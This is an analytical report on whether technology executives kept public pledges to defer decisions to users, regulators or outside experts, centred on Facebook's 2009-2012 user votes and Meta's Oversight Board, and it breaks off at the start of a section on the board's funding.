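# Technology executives' public promises to defer to others, compared with their later decisions

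## What counts as a promise to defer, and how it can be checked

Some technology executives have said publicly that certain decisions should not be theirs. Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive of Facebook, told an audience at Georgetown University in October 2019 that his company should not be making "so many important decisions about speech on our own" (Facebook, *Mark Zuckerberg Stands for Voice and Free Expression*, 2019). In May 2023, OpenAI leaders Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever wrote in *Governance of superintelligence* that people around the world should democratically decide on the "bounds and defaults" of AI systems, though they did not yet know how to design a mechanism for this.

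Both statements concern questions of value. A question of value asks what people ought to want, or which of two good things should give way when they conflict. Evidence can inform the answer, but it cannot settle the matter between people who weigh the two things differently. Measurement can settle a technical question, at least in principle. Zuckerberg's speech contains one of each. He said that Facebook's AI systems identified 99% of the terrorist content it took down before anyone saw it, a figure that an outsider with the data could check. He also asked what should count as dangerous speech online, and no dataset answers that. A Cato Institute commentary reports that he described a trade-off between voice and safety, and that he thought most people did not want private companies to make it by themselves. (The commentary disputes his conclusion that government should set the rules.)

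AI safety decisions often mix questions of fact with questions of value. Testers can find out whether a model is able to copy itself onto outside computers, but how much risk of that to accept before release is a value judgment that someone has to make. A company that treats the risk limit as an engineering detail won't see it as a decision it could defer to others.

A deference pledge is a public statement by a company's leader that someone outside the company should decide a question of value. The recipient is whoever the leader promises will decide: users or the public, lawmakers or regulators, or outside experts.

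In an ordinary safety promise, the company keeps the decision, so it does not count as a promise to defer. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, made such a safety promise on 30 November 2026. *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Anthropic will wait 14 days before it uses a new frontier model, meaning one at or near the highest level of capability yet reached, to improve later ones. The promise may be well worth having, but Anthropic imposed the wait on itself, and nobody outside the company gets a say.

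A general call for regulation is also not enough to count as a promise to defer. Reason (2019) recalled that in 2018, shortly before he testified to Congress, Zuckerberg said the question was "what is the right regulation" and not whether Facebook should face any. He did not make clear which decision he was prepared to give up. He told Congress that a large company has the resources to comply with added rules, while a small one just starting out might struggle, so regulation might even have suited him. A call for regulation becomes a promise to defer when the executive names a decision and says that lawmakers or regulators should make it. Altman did this before the US Senate in May 2023. In testimony collected by AI Impacts (2023), he said he would create an agency to license AI efforts above a certain scale of capabilities, with the power to take a licence away. Under that plan the agency,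 not OpenAI, would make the final decision on whether a powerful model was safe enough.

Companies also run consultations whose results they are free to ignore. In April 2026 OpenAI published a set of policy ideas for superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, and gave an email address for feedback. Quantum Zeitgeist's *OpenAI Proposes Policy Ideas for Advanced AI Development* quotes the company describing them as "a starting point for discussion". Asking for comments does not commit OpenAI to following them, so the invitation is not a deference pledge. The distinction is less clear when a leader says the public should decide and the company then runs a poll it can disregard. The leader's statement still counts as a deference pledge, but the poll makes it an advisory one.

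Some statements are too vague to check. In August 2026 Altman told a podcaster that the right approach is "for people to deeply control the future" (SiliconANGLE, *Sam Altman voices fears that control of AI could be centered in*, 2026). He named no body that would exercise this control and no decision it would make. Political scientists face the same problem with election promises. *The Fulfillment of Parties' Election Pledges* (Thomson, Royed and colleagues, 2016) counts a statement as a pledge only if researchers can gather evidence and argue that the promised action or outcome did or did not happen. It classes "we will ensure that our government shows respect for families" as rhetoric, despite the firm wording. By the same test, Altman's remark is rhetoric too. OpenAI's 2023 statement is only somewhat firmer, but it gives researchers something to check, because it says whom the company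 would defer to and on what subject, and the company said it planned to experiment with a mechanism.

### Five questions for each case

1. What did the leader say that others should decide? The scope can shrink between the speech and the mechanism. Zuckerberg spoke of important decisions about speech in general, while the Oversight Board that he described in the same speech was to rule on whether content stays up or comes down.
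2. Who was the recipient? It also matters who picks the recipient, since a company that appoints its own judges keeps some influence over the verdict.
3. Was the outcome binding or advisory? It is binding if the company has bound itself to follow the outside decision, and advisory if the company may ignore it.
4. What was the trigger, meaning the stated event that starts or ends the promised restraint? The passing of a law is a trigger, and so is a minimum turnout in a vote. Outsiders can see both of these happen. Other conditions are harder to observe. When OpenAI published *People must remain in control of the future* on 30 November 2026, Altman called for limits on how far superintelligence may exceed people, and said that the limits could rise "as confidence in safety measures increases". Much then depends on whose confidence counts.
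5. What did the company do afterwards in its products, its lobbying and its safety decisions? One of these alone can mislead. A company might honour a vote of its users on its own site and in the same month pay lobbyists to defeat a law on the same subject. For AI companies, safety decisions include changes to the safety framework, the published policy on which tests and safeguards a company requires as its models grow more capable.

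### Grading the outcome

This report gives each promise to defer one of four grades, and uses a hypothetical example to show how the grades differ. The founder of a company that sells a chatbot to schools announces that a panel elected by parents will decide whether the chatbot may discuss religion with children under 13, and that the company will follow the panel's decision.

| Grade | When it applies | Invented example |
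|---|---|---|
| Kept | The company followed the outside decision at some cost to itself | The panel votes no. The company switches the topic off and loses a large contract with a group of church schools. |
| Kept in part | The company did some of what it promised, or did it for a time | The company switches the topic off in classrooms but leaves it on in the app that the same children use at home. |
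| Dropped | The company withdrew the pledge, or took the decision itself | The company disbands the panel a week before the vote. |
| Untested | The company has not yet faced a costly choice under the pledge | The panel votes yes, which is what the company had wanted all along. |

The company in the last row did exactly what it promised, but the promise doesn't count because it was easy to keep. Easy promises are kept much more often than hard ones, so counting them would make everyone's record look better. A manuscript by Thomson and colleagues shows the size of this effect in politics, using 18,743 pledges from 54 election campaigns in 12 countries. (The version published later covers more than 20,000 pledges from 57 campaigns.) Parties that entered government at least partly fulfilled 59% of their pledges. The figure was 89% for pledges to leave things as they were, which implies about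 56% for pledges to change something. A company's promise to obey a verdict it already agrees with is much like a party's pledge to change nothing.

In the same study, seven researchers independently graded 40 pledges as fully, partially or not fulfilled, and any two of them agreed 93% of the time on average. Agreement was only 74% when nine researchers had to pick out the pledges in a party manifesto, so there is probably more room for dispute about what counts as a pledge than about whether it was fulfilled. The 93% is somewhat inflated, though, because the graders all worked from evidence that one country specialist had assembled, whereas someone grading a company has to find the evidence first.

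A pledge without a deadline can stay untested indefinitely. Organisations that track politicians' promises face the same problem. *The future of promise tracking*, which Urban and Feldman wrote for the British fact-checking charity Full Fact, has a section on "the problem of 'pending'" and another on when a promise becomes broken. The rule for companies is that a company drops its pledge when it makes the decision it had said others should make, even if it never announces a change of mind. An untested pledge does not count as dropped just because time has passed.

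### Wanting regulation and opposing a bill

Cases are hardest to grade when a company asks for regulation and then opposes a particular bill. It can have honest reasons, since the bill may cover the wrong companies or require a test that nobody knows how to run. OpenAI's leaders wrote in 2023 that companies and open-source projects should be free to build models below "a significant capability threshold" without licences or audits. Opposing a bill that required a licence for every small model would be consistent with that statement.

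But a company can find such an objection to any bill. Axios' *What AI CEOs still don't get about Washington*, from April 2026, gives the cynical reading that AI companies can float sweeping ideas they know are unlikely to go anywhere "and still claim they warned Washington". If every objection counts as good faith, no amount of lobbying could show that a pledge is empty. However, it would be unreasonable to expect a company to support every AI bill.

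The test used here falls between the two. It is whether the company backed any binding rule that fitted its own description when one was under consideration. A binding rule has the force of law, so a voluntary code does not qualify. A rule is under consideration once a legislator has introduced it or a regulator has formally proposed it.

The description has to come from the company's own leaders and predate the bill. Otherwise the company could rewrite it each time to exclude whatever lawmakers had just proposed. Altman's Senate testimony meets this standard. Besides the licensing agency, he asked for audits by independent experts and for safety standards that a model must pass before deployment, such as a test of whether it can replicate itself and escape. In written answers after the hearing he was more guarded, and supported licensing for "future generations" of the most capable models.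 When a leader's versions differ like this, it is fairer to use the narrower one, because a company that opposes a bill fitting even that version cannot argue that the bill went too far. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has given a newer description. Parks (2026), in *Dario Amodei renews call for AI guardrails with second public essay*, reports that he called on 30 November 2026 for "five central elements" in AI legislation, which readers can compare with the bills of the next Congress.

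A bill only has to match the description in its main parts. To count as backing it, a company must support it publicly while the outcome is still open. The company may ask for amendments if it supports the bill once it gets them. If no matching rule was ever proposed, the pledge is untested on this point.

This test is lenient. A company could pass it by endorsing one mild bill after fighting several stronger ones that fit its description equally well, or by endorsing a bill that had no chance of becoming law. The grade therefore also depends on the rest of the company's lobbying.

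### Where lobbying leaves a record

Companies usually want people to know when they support a bill. Their opposition can be quieter, and in the United States the evidence of it is scattered.

Federal law requires a company with its own lobbyists to register once it spends more than $16,000 on lobbying in a quarter, according to the *Lobbying Disclosure Act Guidance* (2025) from the Secretary of the Senate and Clerk of the House. Its quarterly reports must list the issues and bill numbers it lobbied on, the houses of Congress and agencies it contacted, the lobbyists involved and an estimate of its spending. The company does not have to state its position, so a report can show that it lobbied on a bill without showing which side it was on. Two companies' spending totals are not always comparable, because the law permits different accounting methods. Under one method, a company leaves out most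 of its lobbying of state officials and the cost of advertisements that urge citizens to contact their representatives. Under others, borrowed from tax law, it may not subtract state or grassroots lobbying.

Companies in an industry fund trade associations through dues, and many of these associations lobby for their members. A member that files its own disclosures must include the share of its dues that the association spends on lobbying. Under the disclosure guidance, paying dues and attending general meetings count as only a passive role in that lobbying. A company can therefore praise regulation in its own name while a group it helps fund works against a bill. The group's opposition is evidence against the company, but weaker than a letter of opposition from the company itself, unless the company helped choose the group's position.

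A super PAC is a political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give to candidates. Super PACs emerged from court rulings in and after 2010, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Super PACs in Federal Elections*. They must report their donors to the Federal Election Commission, although the reports do not always show the original source of the money. They also may not coordinate their spending with a candidate or party, as the Congressional Research Service's *PACs and Super PACs in Federal Election Campaigns* explains. Money spent to unseat a bill's sponsor may be more useful for grading a pledge than a disclosure form, because its target is visible.

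Under federal preemption, a US national law or order overrides state laws on the same subject. By April 2026, efforts to preempt state action on AI had repeatedly failed, Axios reported. Preemption complicates the test for opposition to a bill, because a company may oppose a state bill by saying it prefers a single national standard. If it then backs a national standard that imposes real duties, it has backed a binding rule. A company that backs a measure that would only remove state laws has asked for less regulation, even if it calls the measure a national standard.

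The nine cases examined with these tools run from Facebook's user votes of 2009 to the AI companies' proposals of November 2026. They were chosen because they are well documented, not at random. They favour large American companies and disputes that attracted reporters, and probably leave out some pledges that companies quietly kept. The share of dropped pledges among the nine is therefore not an estimate of how often technology companies in general drop theirs.

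## Facebook's user votes on its own rules, 2009 to 2012

In February 2009 Facebook changed its terms of service. The consumer website Consumerist alleged that the new terms gave the company complete control of users' photos and other data, even after they deleted their accounts. Zuckerberg at first defended the change. According to ABC News' *Facebook To Adopt New Governing Documents* (2009), he restored the old terms after the Electronic Privacy Information Center, an advocacy group, threatened to complain to the US Federal Trade Commission.

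He then offered users much more than the old terms. FindLaw (2009) quoted him calling the terms "the governing document" for everyone on the service and saying they had to "reflect the principles and values of the people using the service". On 26 February he promised those people a vote. He was pledging to defer to users on a question of value, namely what a company may do with the things people share on its site.

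### How the votes were meant to work

Facebook (2009) published two drafts that day, a list of ten principles and a Statement of Rights and Responsibilities to replace the terms of service. Later changes would go through these steps:

1. Facebook publishes a draft.
2. Users comment on it. They had 30 days for the first drafts, and later periods would vary in length.
3. Facebook considers the comments and publishes a final proposal.
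4. If more than 7,000 users have commented, Facebook holds a vote. (It promised a vote on the first two documents in any case.)
5. If more than 30% of all active registered users vote, the result is binding. Below that, it is advisory.

The pledge did not cover new products, which would have to comply with the governing documents but would not be put to a user vote. In his blog post (copied on a personal blog as *interesting news at faceplant*), Zuckerberg cited the launch of News Feed as an example of why Facebook had to "continue to make independent decisions about products". Facebook also kept the right to change the documents for "legal or administrative reasons" without comment or a vote, as the Minnesota Daily noted. In *Comments on Facebook's Proposed Governance Scheme*, five Cambridge computer scientists (Bonneau, Preibusch and colleagues, 2009) objected that "administrative" was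 undefined, and added that Facebook would choose the options on the ballot and decide which users counted as active.

The most important rule was that a vote was binding only if 30% of users took part. Scientific American's *Will Facebook let members vote on proposed changes?* put that threshold at 52.5 million votes in February 2009, when Facebook had 175 million users. It rose to 60 million by the first vote in April, when the site had 200 million users, and to 300 million, nearly the population of the United States, when the site reached one billion users.

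Facebook did not raise the 7,000-comment threshold for calling a vote as its membership grew. The threshold equaled one comment for every 25,000 users at the start and about one for every 143,000 at a billion users. eWeek's *Facebook to End User Voting on Privacy Policies* pointed out that growth had made a vote too easy to trigger and the turnout needed to make it binding harder to reach.

### The three votes

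| Vote | Active users | Votes needed to bind | Votes cast | Turnout | Share for Facebook's proposal | What Facebook did |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2009 | 200 million | 60 million | 665,654 | 0.33% | about 74% | Adopted its proposal |
| June 2012 | over 900 million | over 270 million | 342,632 | 0.04% | 13% | Adopted its proposal |
| December 2012 | 1.06 billion | 318 million | 668,872 | 0.06% | 12% | Adopted its proposal |

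In April 2009 users chose between the old terms and the new documents, which stated that people own what they post and that Facebook's permission to use it ends when they delete it. The Los Angeles Times' *Facebook governance vote is a homework assignment no one did* put turnout at 0.32%, slightly below what the final count implies. The result was only advisory under the rules, but Facebook said it would honour it once an outside auditor had checked the count. "Our plan is to follow what our users are advising," a spokesman said in MediaPost's *Facebook Voters Approve New TOS*. The promise was easy to keep because users had voted for the new documents, which Facebook also wanted.

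Most later changes never went to a vote. *A Democracy called Facebook?*, by Engelmann, Grossklags and Papakyriakopoulos, counts twelve proposals between 2009 and 2012. Eleven of them needed 7,000 comments to trigger a vote, and two received that many.

The first of those two votes came in spring 2012, after the Austrian privacy activist Max Schrems urged users to post a ready-made comment demanding one. EPIC's *Facebook Users Force Vote on Privacy Changes* (2012) counted 10,500 comments in English and 30,000 on the German version. Facebook's privacy chief, Erin Egan, told TechCrunch that "unfortunately the result is a vote". One of the proposed changes relaxed a 180-day limit on storing some advertising data. Of the 342,632 people who voted, 297,883 wanted to keep the existing rules, according to the company statement reproduced in the Benton Institute's *Results of the Facebook Site Governance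 Vote*. Silicon Republic's *Facebook vote gets low turnout, results ignored* (2012) reported that Facebook adopted the changes within hours of the vote closing.

The last vote was on a proposal to end user voting, which Elliot Schrage, Facebook's vice president for communications and public policy, made in November 2012. The proposal would also introduce new message filters and let Facebook share data with affiliates such as Instagram, and users had to accept or reject it as a whole. They voted against it by 589,141 to 79,731. This time Facebook applied its turnout threshold. Schrage wrote in *Our Site Governance Vote* that the results were advisory unless more than 30% of users voted, and that the company had decided to adopt its proposal.

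Facebook overruled its users in two of the three votes, which broke none of its own voting rules because all three results were advisory. In the other vote, users agreed with the company, so none of the votes changed anything it had proposed.

Earlier protests had influenced Facebook more than the 2012 vote did. EPIC's *88% of Facebook Users Oppose Changes to Privacy Policy and Voting Rights* recalled that Facebook had withdrawn the February 2009 terms after 150,000 users joined a group against them. In 2007 it had retreated from its Beacon marketing scheme after 50,000 signed a petition. Both protests involved far fewer people than the 589,141 whose votes failed to move the company in 2012. The 2009 protest, however, also came with hostile press and the threat of a federal complaint. This fits what Bonneau and colleagues had argued before the first vote, that only bad publicity and the risk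 of users leaving truly influenced the company.

### A threshold out of reach

After the first vote, Facebook's general counsel, Ted Ullyot, said that the site would consider lowering the threshold (Ortutay, 2009, *Facebook to adopt new rules despite vote shortfall*). Facebook never lowered it. When the June 2012 vote opened, Schrage wrote in *The Facebook Site Governance Vote* that "we have not changed our site governance process since 2009". The next change he proposed was to end the voting. The company may have considered a lower threshold, but that is nearly impossible to check from outside.

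Many people suspected that Facebook had chosen the 30% threshold so that the votes would fail, according to Consumerist's *Facebook Voting Has Ended; New Terms Being Considered Despite Small Turnout* (2009), which admitted to having been sceptical too. Bonneau and colleagues called the scheme "democracy theatre", after "security theatre", security engineers' term for measures that reassure people without protecting them. They thought the 30% figure was probably unrealistic and said that no justification had been given for it.

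The public evidence doesn't establish what Facebook intended in February 2009. No company of that size had tried such a vote, and Facebook may have overestimated how much people cared about terms of service. It no longer had that excuse after the April vote, when it knew it had needed 90 times as many votes as it got, so keeping the turnout requirement for three more years is harder to defend than setting it. One of the largest protest groups on the site, which opposed both the new layout and the new terms, had 2.7 million members at the time. If all of them had voted and nobody else had, turnout would have been under 1.4%.

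Facebook's main defence was that it had publicised the votes and few people were interested. In 2009 it put a notice on every user's home page, and MediaPost reported that fewer than 1% of those who saw it took part. Before the December 2012 vote it emailed more than a billion people, according to Talking Points Memo's *Facebook Emailed More Than 1B Users About Governance Vote*.

Critics did not accept that Facebook had made a real effort to publicize the votes. Computerwoche's *User vote on Facebook privacy policies hasn't stemmed criticism* quotes Schrems as saying that Facebook in effect "hid the polling center" for the June vote, and also reports the company's claim to have shown users nearly a billion notices. Engelmann and colleagues found users complaining in December that the email had gone to a spam folder, or that they had seen it only after the vote closed. They also cited an experiment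 on 61 million users during the 2010 congressional elections, in which Facebook's messages measurably raised turnout, and argued that the company used nothing as effective for its own votes.

The December vote needed about 475 times as many voters as it got. Better publicity would surely have brought in more, but it is hard to believe any campaign could have closed that gap. I think the low interest was real, but it is an argument for changing the threshold, and Facebook treated it as a reason to disregard the people who did vote.

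Some minimum turnout is reasonable, because without one a small organised group could rewrite the rules for everyone, and Schrems had shown how quickly such a group could form. After the first vote, the law professor Anita Ramasastry asked whether 600,000 users could bind all the others. But in *The Failure of Facebook's Voter Experiment* (2009), she also thought that requiring 60 million votes was unrealistic and that Facebook should lower the threshold. She warned that the company might one day use the low turnout as a reason to stop holding votes.

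Facebook gave a different reason in November 2012. Schrage (2012), in *Proposed Updates to our Governing Documents*, argued that the 7,000-comment trigger rewarded the quantity of comments over their quality. His argument had some merit. Engelmann and colleagues analysed 5,269 comments from around the final vote and found many pasted declarations, including some that forbade Facebook to use the writer's data, which had no legal effect. However, Facebook itself had made the number of comments the trigger, which gave users who wanted a vote good reason to post as many as they could.

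Schrage also maintained that comments were the useful part of the process. He wrote that by June 2012 Facebook had processed more than 150,000 of them and made dozens of substantive changes in response. Engelmann and colleagues judged that comments had little or no influence on the decisions. In December, Schrage gave the example of new language to clarify the plan for sharing data with affiliates. The new language may have helped readers, but Facebook went ahead with the sharing.

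He also argued that regulators now held the company to account. Facebook had agreed to regular privacy audits in a settlement with the Federal Trade Commission, the Irish data protection authority had examined its practices, and since its stock market listing it also answered to the US securities regulator. These bodies can punish a company, which an advisory vote cannot, but they enforce existing law, and Facebook could still write any terms the law allowed. EPIC and another privacy group, the Center for Digital Democracy, asked Zuckerberg to withdraw the plan. Their letter, which ITWeb quoted, called the threshold "unreasonably high" but objected to scrapping the vote.

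### What replaced the vote

Facebook kept a seven-day comment period for significant changes. It also added a page where users could ask the chief privacy officer questions and regular webcasts in which she would answer them, but none of these measures bound the company to do anything.

In 2022 Facebook's parent company, by then renamed Meta, began to consult the public in a different way, through Community Forums. Its Oversight Board for content decisions had started two years earlier. For the forums, Meta brings together people chosen to represent each country's population. They read briefing material, discuss the topic in groups of eight to ten and question experts. Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab helps design and run the process, and surveys participants before and after to see how their views have changed.

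After a pilot on climate misinformation with 257 people, Meta held a forum on bullying in virtual reality with over 6,000 participants from 32 countries. At a 2023 forum, Meta asked 1,545 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States what principles should guide AI chatbots. *Leading the Way in Governance Innovation With Community Forums on AI* (Broxmeyer, 2024) reports that most thought a chatbot could draw on past conversations, or behave like a human, as long as users were informed. Another 887 people in five countries took part in 2024.

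In November 2025 Meta and five other companies, including Microsoft and PayPal, consulted 503 people in India and the United States about AI agents (systems that carry out tasks for a user). Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* reports that participants were wary of agents handling high-risk medical or financial tasks, but more open to them if the user had to give final approval. At a forum on wearable devices the same month, 550 people were asked who should decide the rules for that technology, according to Meta's list.

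Such a forum avoids the turnout problem. A sample of 1,500 can represent a country's opinion better than 600,000 self-selected voters, and campaigners cannot flood it with supporters. Meta could therefore promise to follow a forum's verdict on a narrow question without fear that a small faction would decide the result, but it has not done so. Meta says that the findings "inform" its products and policies, and Broxmeyer wrote that they "can help plan for future work". The company credits the forum on virtual reality with a direct role in one new feature, a speech-detection tool called mute assist. But Meta prefers broad topics with several possible solutions, and a finding that people want to be informed leaves the company much freedom in how to inform them. The forums are consultations, so they do not renew the 2009 pledge, and this report does not grade them separately.

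Facebook dropped its 2009 pledge to let user votes decide its rules if turnout was high enough. It kept a turnout requirement that it knew users could not meet, then took away the vote against the wishes of 88% of those who took part. There is a case for rating the pledge "kept in part", since Facebook held the votes it had promised and ran the comment process for almost four years.

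## Facebook's call for regulation and its Oversight Board, 2018 to 2026

In November 2018, six years after Facebook ended its user votes, Zuckerberg again offered to let others make some of the company's decisions, this time outside experts. He wrote that Facebook should not decide so much about free expression and safety by itself, and announced an independent body to hear appeals. A few months later, he made a similar offer to lawmakers.

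In March 2019, Zuckerberg asked lawmakers for new rules on harmful content, elections, privacy and data portability (people's ability to move their data from one service to another). He wrote in *Four Ideas to Regulate the Internet* that lawmakers often told him Facebook had too much power over speech, and that he agreed. He repeated the call in February 2020 in *Big Tech Needs More Regulation*. He wrote that platforms trade off values such as free expression and safety every day, and that whether people see a decision as legitimate often matters as much as whether it is right. He accepted that good regulation might hurt Facebook's business in the near term, and warned that the company would not agree with every proposal.

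These are two separate deference pledges, with different recipients, and Meta has treated them differently.

### How the board works

The Oversight Board began work in 2020. Users can appeal to the board over Meta's decision to remove a post or leave it up, and Meta can refer cases itself. The board chooses which cases to hear. According to the Oversight Board's *Case Decisions and Policy Advisory Opinions*, the board checks whether Meta followed its own policies, values and human rights commitments, and Meta must carry out the board's decision. The board's charter makes an exception where doing so could break the law.

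Meta's pledge to defer to the board is binding only for rulings on particular posts. If the board thinks the underlying rule is wrong, it can recommend a change, and Meta has 60 days to reply and may refuse. Meta can also ask the board for a policy advisory opinion on a broader question, which it may disregard too.

In 2023, the board ordered Meta to remove a video in which Hun Sen, then prime minister of Cambodia, threatened his opponents with violence. It also recommended suspending his accounts for six months. Meta removed the video but declined to suspend the accounts.

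The board's binding rulings cover very few posts. According to Tech Brew's *Meta may cut the cord on its "supreme court"*, the board had reviewed just over 200 cases by April 2026, or about three a month. Zuckerberg has said that if Meta's systems wrongly removed just 1% of posts, it would affect millions of people. The board can influence moderation at that scale only if Meta acts on its recommendations.

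Facebook chose the Oversight Board's first four co-chairs, who then selected the other founding members together with the company. It funds the board through an irrevocable trust, so it cannot take back money it has contributed, but it can decide not to contribute more.

### What "implemented" means

The Oversight Board's *2024 Annual Report Highlights Board's Impact in the Year of Elections* counts 317 recommendations since 2021. It puts 74% of them in a group that combines those Meta has implemented, those in progress, and those that Meta "reports as work it already does". The share Meta has implemented must be lower than 74%, unless the other two categories are empty. For the third category, the board relies on Meta's description of its own work.

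Meta, which keeps a separate count, had responded to 326 of the Oversight Board's recommendations by the end of 2025, according to *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board* (Turner, 2026). An appendix by Meta lists 89 that it was still tracking in the second half of that year. Meta classed 21 as complete, 49 as in progress and 17 as long term, and planned no further updates on the other two.

Meta can label a recommendation "complete" without having done what the board asked. Eight of the 21 recommendations concern transparency, and Meta groups them into six entries because some are similar. It labels all six both "complete" and "implementing in part". For four of the six, the board had stated in advance what would count as implementation, and Meta does not report meeting that test for any of them.

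| What the board wanted | The board's test | What Meta reported before marking it complete |
|---|---|---|
| Research on whether penalties deter accounts that repeatedly spread misinformation | Meta shares the results with the board and publishes a summary | Policy updates and internal work on repeat offenders, but no research results |
| Figures on governments' requests to review posts for health misinformation | A separate section in Meta's enforcement report | Existing reports and case studies |
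| Quick access to Meta's Content Library for researchers who had used CrowdTangle | A full list of those researchers, with at least 75% admitted within three weeks | A new application portal. Meta declined to share a list, citing privacy |
| A Content Library at least as useful as CrowdTangle | A survey in which at least 75% of users say they can do their research with it | User feedback and new types of data, but no survey |

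(CrowdTangle was a tool for tracking which posts were spreading. Meta closed it in 2024 and offered the Content Library instead.)

Meta publishes the board's test directly above its own answer, so a patient reader can see the gap between them, but the totals don't show it. In the totals, a change that costs Meta money or reduces its power also counts the same as a clearer sentence in a help page.

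The board's recommendations have still changed some things for users. The board says they led Meta to label AI-made content. Turner reports that Meta now notifies nearly all users whose content it restricts under local law after a formal government report. Over one year, the notification rate rose by 9% on Facebook and 16% on Instagram.

### Trump's suspension and the list of protected accounts

Facebook suspended Donald Trump's accounts in January 2021, after his supporters attacked the US Capitol, and asked the board to review the decision. In May the board upheld the suspension but objected to making it indefinite, because Facebook's rules included no such penalty. It gave the company six months to choose a proportionate penalty.

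Facebook responded to the ruling within a month by setting Trump's suspension at two years, and it restored his accounts in early 2023. The company followed the ruling, but doing so required little of it, since the board had agreed that Trump should be off the site. The board also refused to make the hardest part of the decision, and accused Facebook of avoiding its own responsibilities by imposing a vague penalty and asking others to resolve it. Facebook had promised to defer to the board on a question that the board thought Facebook should answer first.

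One recommendation from that case took over four years to close. The board had asked Facebook to publish how many accounts and pages it restricted, and why, by region and country. Meta's appendix marks this as complete because the company now gives such figures in reports under the EU's Digital Services Act, though they cover only EU countries.

Facebook did not fully inform its Oversight Board about cross-check, a programme that gives posts from selected accounts extra human review before the company acts against them. Facebook did not mention the programme when it referred Donald Trump's case to the board, and disclosed it only after the board asked how it had treated Trump's page. The board had been issuing rulings for eight months when it learned the programme's true size from The Wall Street Journal, which revealed in September 2021 that cross-check had shielded celebrities and politicians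 from normal enforcement and had covered at least 5.8 million users in 2020.

Meta then asked for the board's advice on cross-check. In December 2022 the board concluded that the programme served Meta's business interests more than its human rights commitments, and made 32 recommendations. Meta accepted most of them at least in part, but refused to tell the public which accounts were in the programme.

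The programme's problems came up again in October 2026, when a New Mexico judge ordered Meta to pay $25 billion for misleading Facebook users about privacy and its hate speech rules (Stan, 2026, *Meta to pay $25B in New Mexico case over misleading Facebook users*). The state had argued, among other things, that some high-profile accounts got lighter scrutiny under those rules. Meta plans to appeal.

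In the same week, the Oversight Board (2026) complained that an account had too little protection. Meta had mistakenly taken action against the Instagram account of No Kings, a US protest movement, shortly before the midterm elections. The board's co-chairs said it was unclear why cross-check, Meta's extra review for prominent accounts, had not included the movement's accounts. Such review can therefore be reasonable, but outsiders still cannot check whom Meta chooses to protect.

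### The changes of January 2025

On 7 January 2025 Zuckerberg announced in a video that Meta would replace its US fact-checking programme, in which outside organisations assessed posts for accuracy, with Community Notes. Users write these notes to add context to a post, and a note appears only if people who usually disagree with each other approve it. *Mark Zuckerberg Announces Major Changes to Meta's Content Moderation Policies and Operations* (Hendrix, 2025) includes transcripts of the video and of a television interview with Joel Kaplan, Meta's chief global affairs officer.

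Zuckerberg also dropped several rules on what people could say about immigration and gender. Meta would stop scanning posts for less serious violations and wait for someone to report them. He had said earlier that his company should not make this kind of decision about speech alone.

The board did not know in advance about the change to the hate speech rules. "This actually came as a surprise to us," its co-chair Michael McConnell said in NPR's *Meta Oversight Board co-chair responds to company's decision to end fact-checking* (2025). It is less clear whether Meta told the board in advance about the fact-checking decision, because the interviewer did not ask. But Meta seems unlikely to have consulted the board in any depth, since the co-chairs said in their first statement that they looked forward to learning about the changes "in greater detail" (quoted in Hetzner, *Meta's oversight board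 blindsided by Mark Zuckerberg's decision*, 2025). In the same statement, *Oversight Board to Engage with Meta on its Fact-Checking Replacement*, Aswad, McConnell and San Martín called it essential that content decisions have "maximum input from voices outside of Meta".

Zuckerberg gave his reasons in the video. He said that Meta's complex systems for policing content made too many mistakes, and that the fact-checkers were "too politically biased" and had destroyed more trust than they created. He also called the recent US elections a "cultural tipping point" towards speech. Kaplan added that the Biden administration had pressed Meta to remove posts about Covid, including satire, though he acknowledged that the decisions were ultimately Meta's. He said that a president who supported free expression now gave the company room to return to its founder's values.

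Some of this has support from outside the company. McConnell thought there was "pretty overwhelming evidence" that fact-checkers had corrected the right more than the left, though he said people disagreed about why. But Reuters' *Meta's oversight board rebukes company over policy overhaul* notes that Meta gave no examples of overreach and no data on error rates. Speaking for himself, McConnell said the timing looked like "buckling to political pressure" and that he would have preferred the reforms to come in a less partisan period.

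Community Notes leaves the judgment to users, and Kaplan said in an interview that individuals should be able to decide for themselves what to say. A more generous reading is that Meta gave power to users rather than taking it back. But users did not choose the new system or the new hate speech rules, and Kaplan said in the same interview that there was "no question" that what happens at Meta comes from Zuckerberg.

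In April 2025 the board formally responded that Meta had announced the changes "hastily, in a departure from regular procedure", and had not said publicly whether it had first examined their effects on human rights. The board made 17 recommendations and issued its first rulings on posts since the overhaul. It upheld some of Meta's decisions to leave posts up and ordered the removal of other posts that contained racist slurs. Meta welcomed the rulings that favoured leaving content up or restoring it, and did not comment on the rest.

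In one recommendation, the board asked Meta to compare Community Notes with fact-checking, publish the results, and update the board every six months. At the end of 2025 Meta was still "assessing feasibility".

Meta consulted the board before taking Community Notes abroad. Its request for an opinion, which the board accepted in November 2025, asked only which countries Meta should leave out and what to consider in choosing them. The board went beyond those questions, and Full Fact's *Meta Oversight Board thinks Community Notes are inadequate as a standalone solution* quotes the board's "serious doubts" about how far the notes can address harmful misinformation, since they appear late and in small numbers.

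Tech Brew reports that only 900 notes were published in the United States in the first six months, while roughly 35 million posts in the EU carried fact-checkers' labels over the same period. The comparison overstates fact-checking's output, because Meta copies one fact-check onto many similar posts. By September 2026 the US total had passed 50,000 notes from 1.4 million contributors, and more than 200 million people had seen one in July. Mündges (2026), in *Meta Brings Community Notes to LatAm Without Showing What Success Looks Like*, calculates that this is 0.036 published notes per contributor and argues that such figures are little help in judging whether the system works.

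That month Meta announced tests of Community Notes in 16 Latin American countries. *Meta teste les Community Notes en Amérique latine* (Loupia, 2026) reports that fact-checking continues there during the tests and that the public cannot yet see the notes. The Oversight Board (2026) acknowledged that Meta was following its advice to test carefully, but said it had not received a report it had requested on how Meta would decide when to move beyond testing. Meta had told the board that notes and fact-checking served different purposes, but in its announcement it raised the possibility of phasing out fact-checking. *Oversight board asks Meta not to replace fact-checking with Community Notes* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that Meta wants notes to become its standard way of adding context.

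The board had more influence here than in January 2025 because Meta consulted it before acting, but the board still has no power to stop the expansion.

### Who pays for the board

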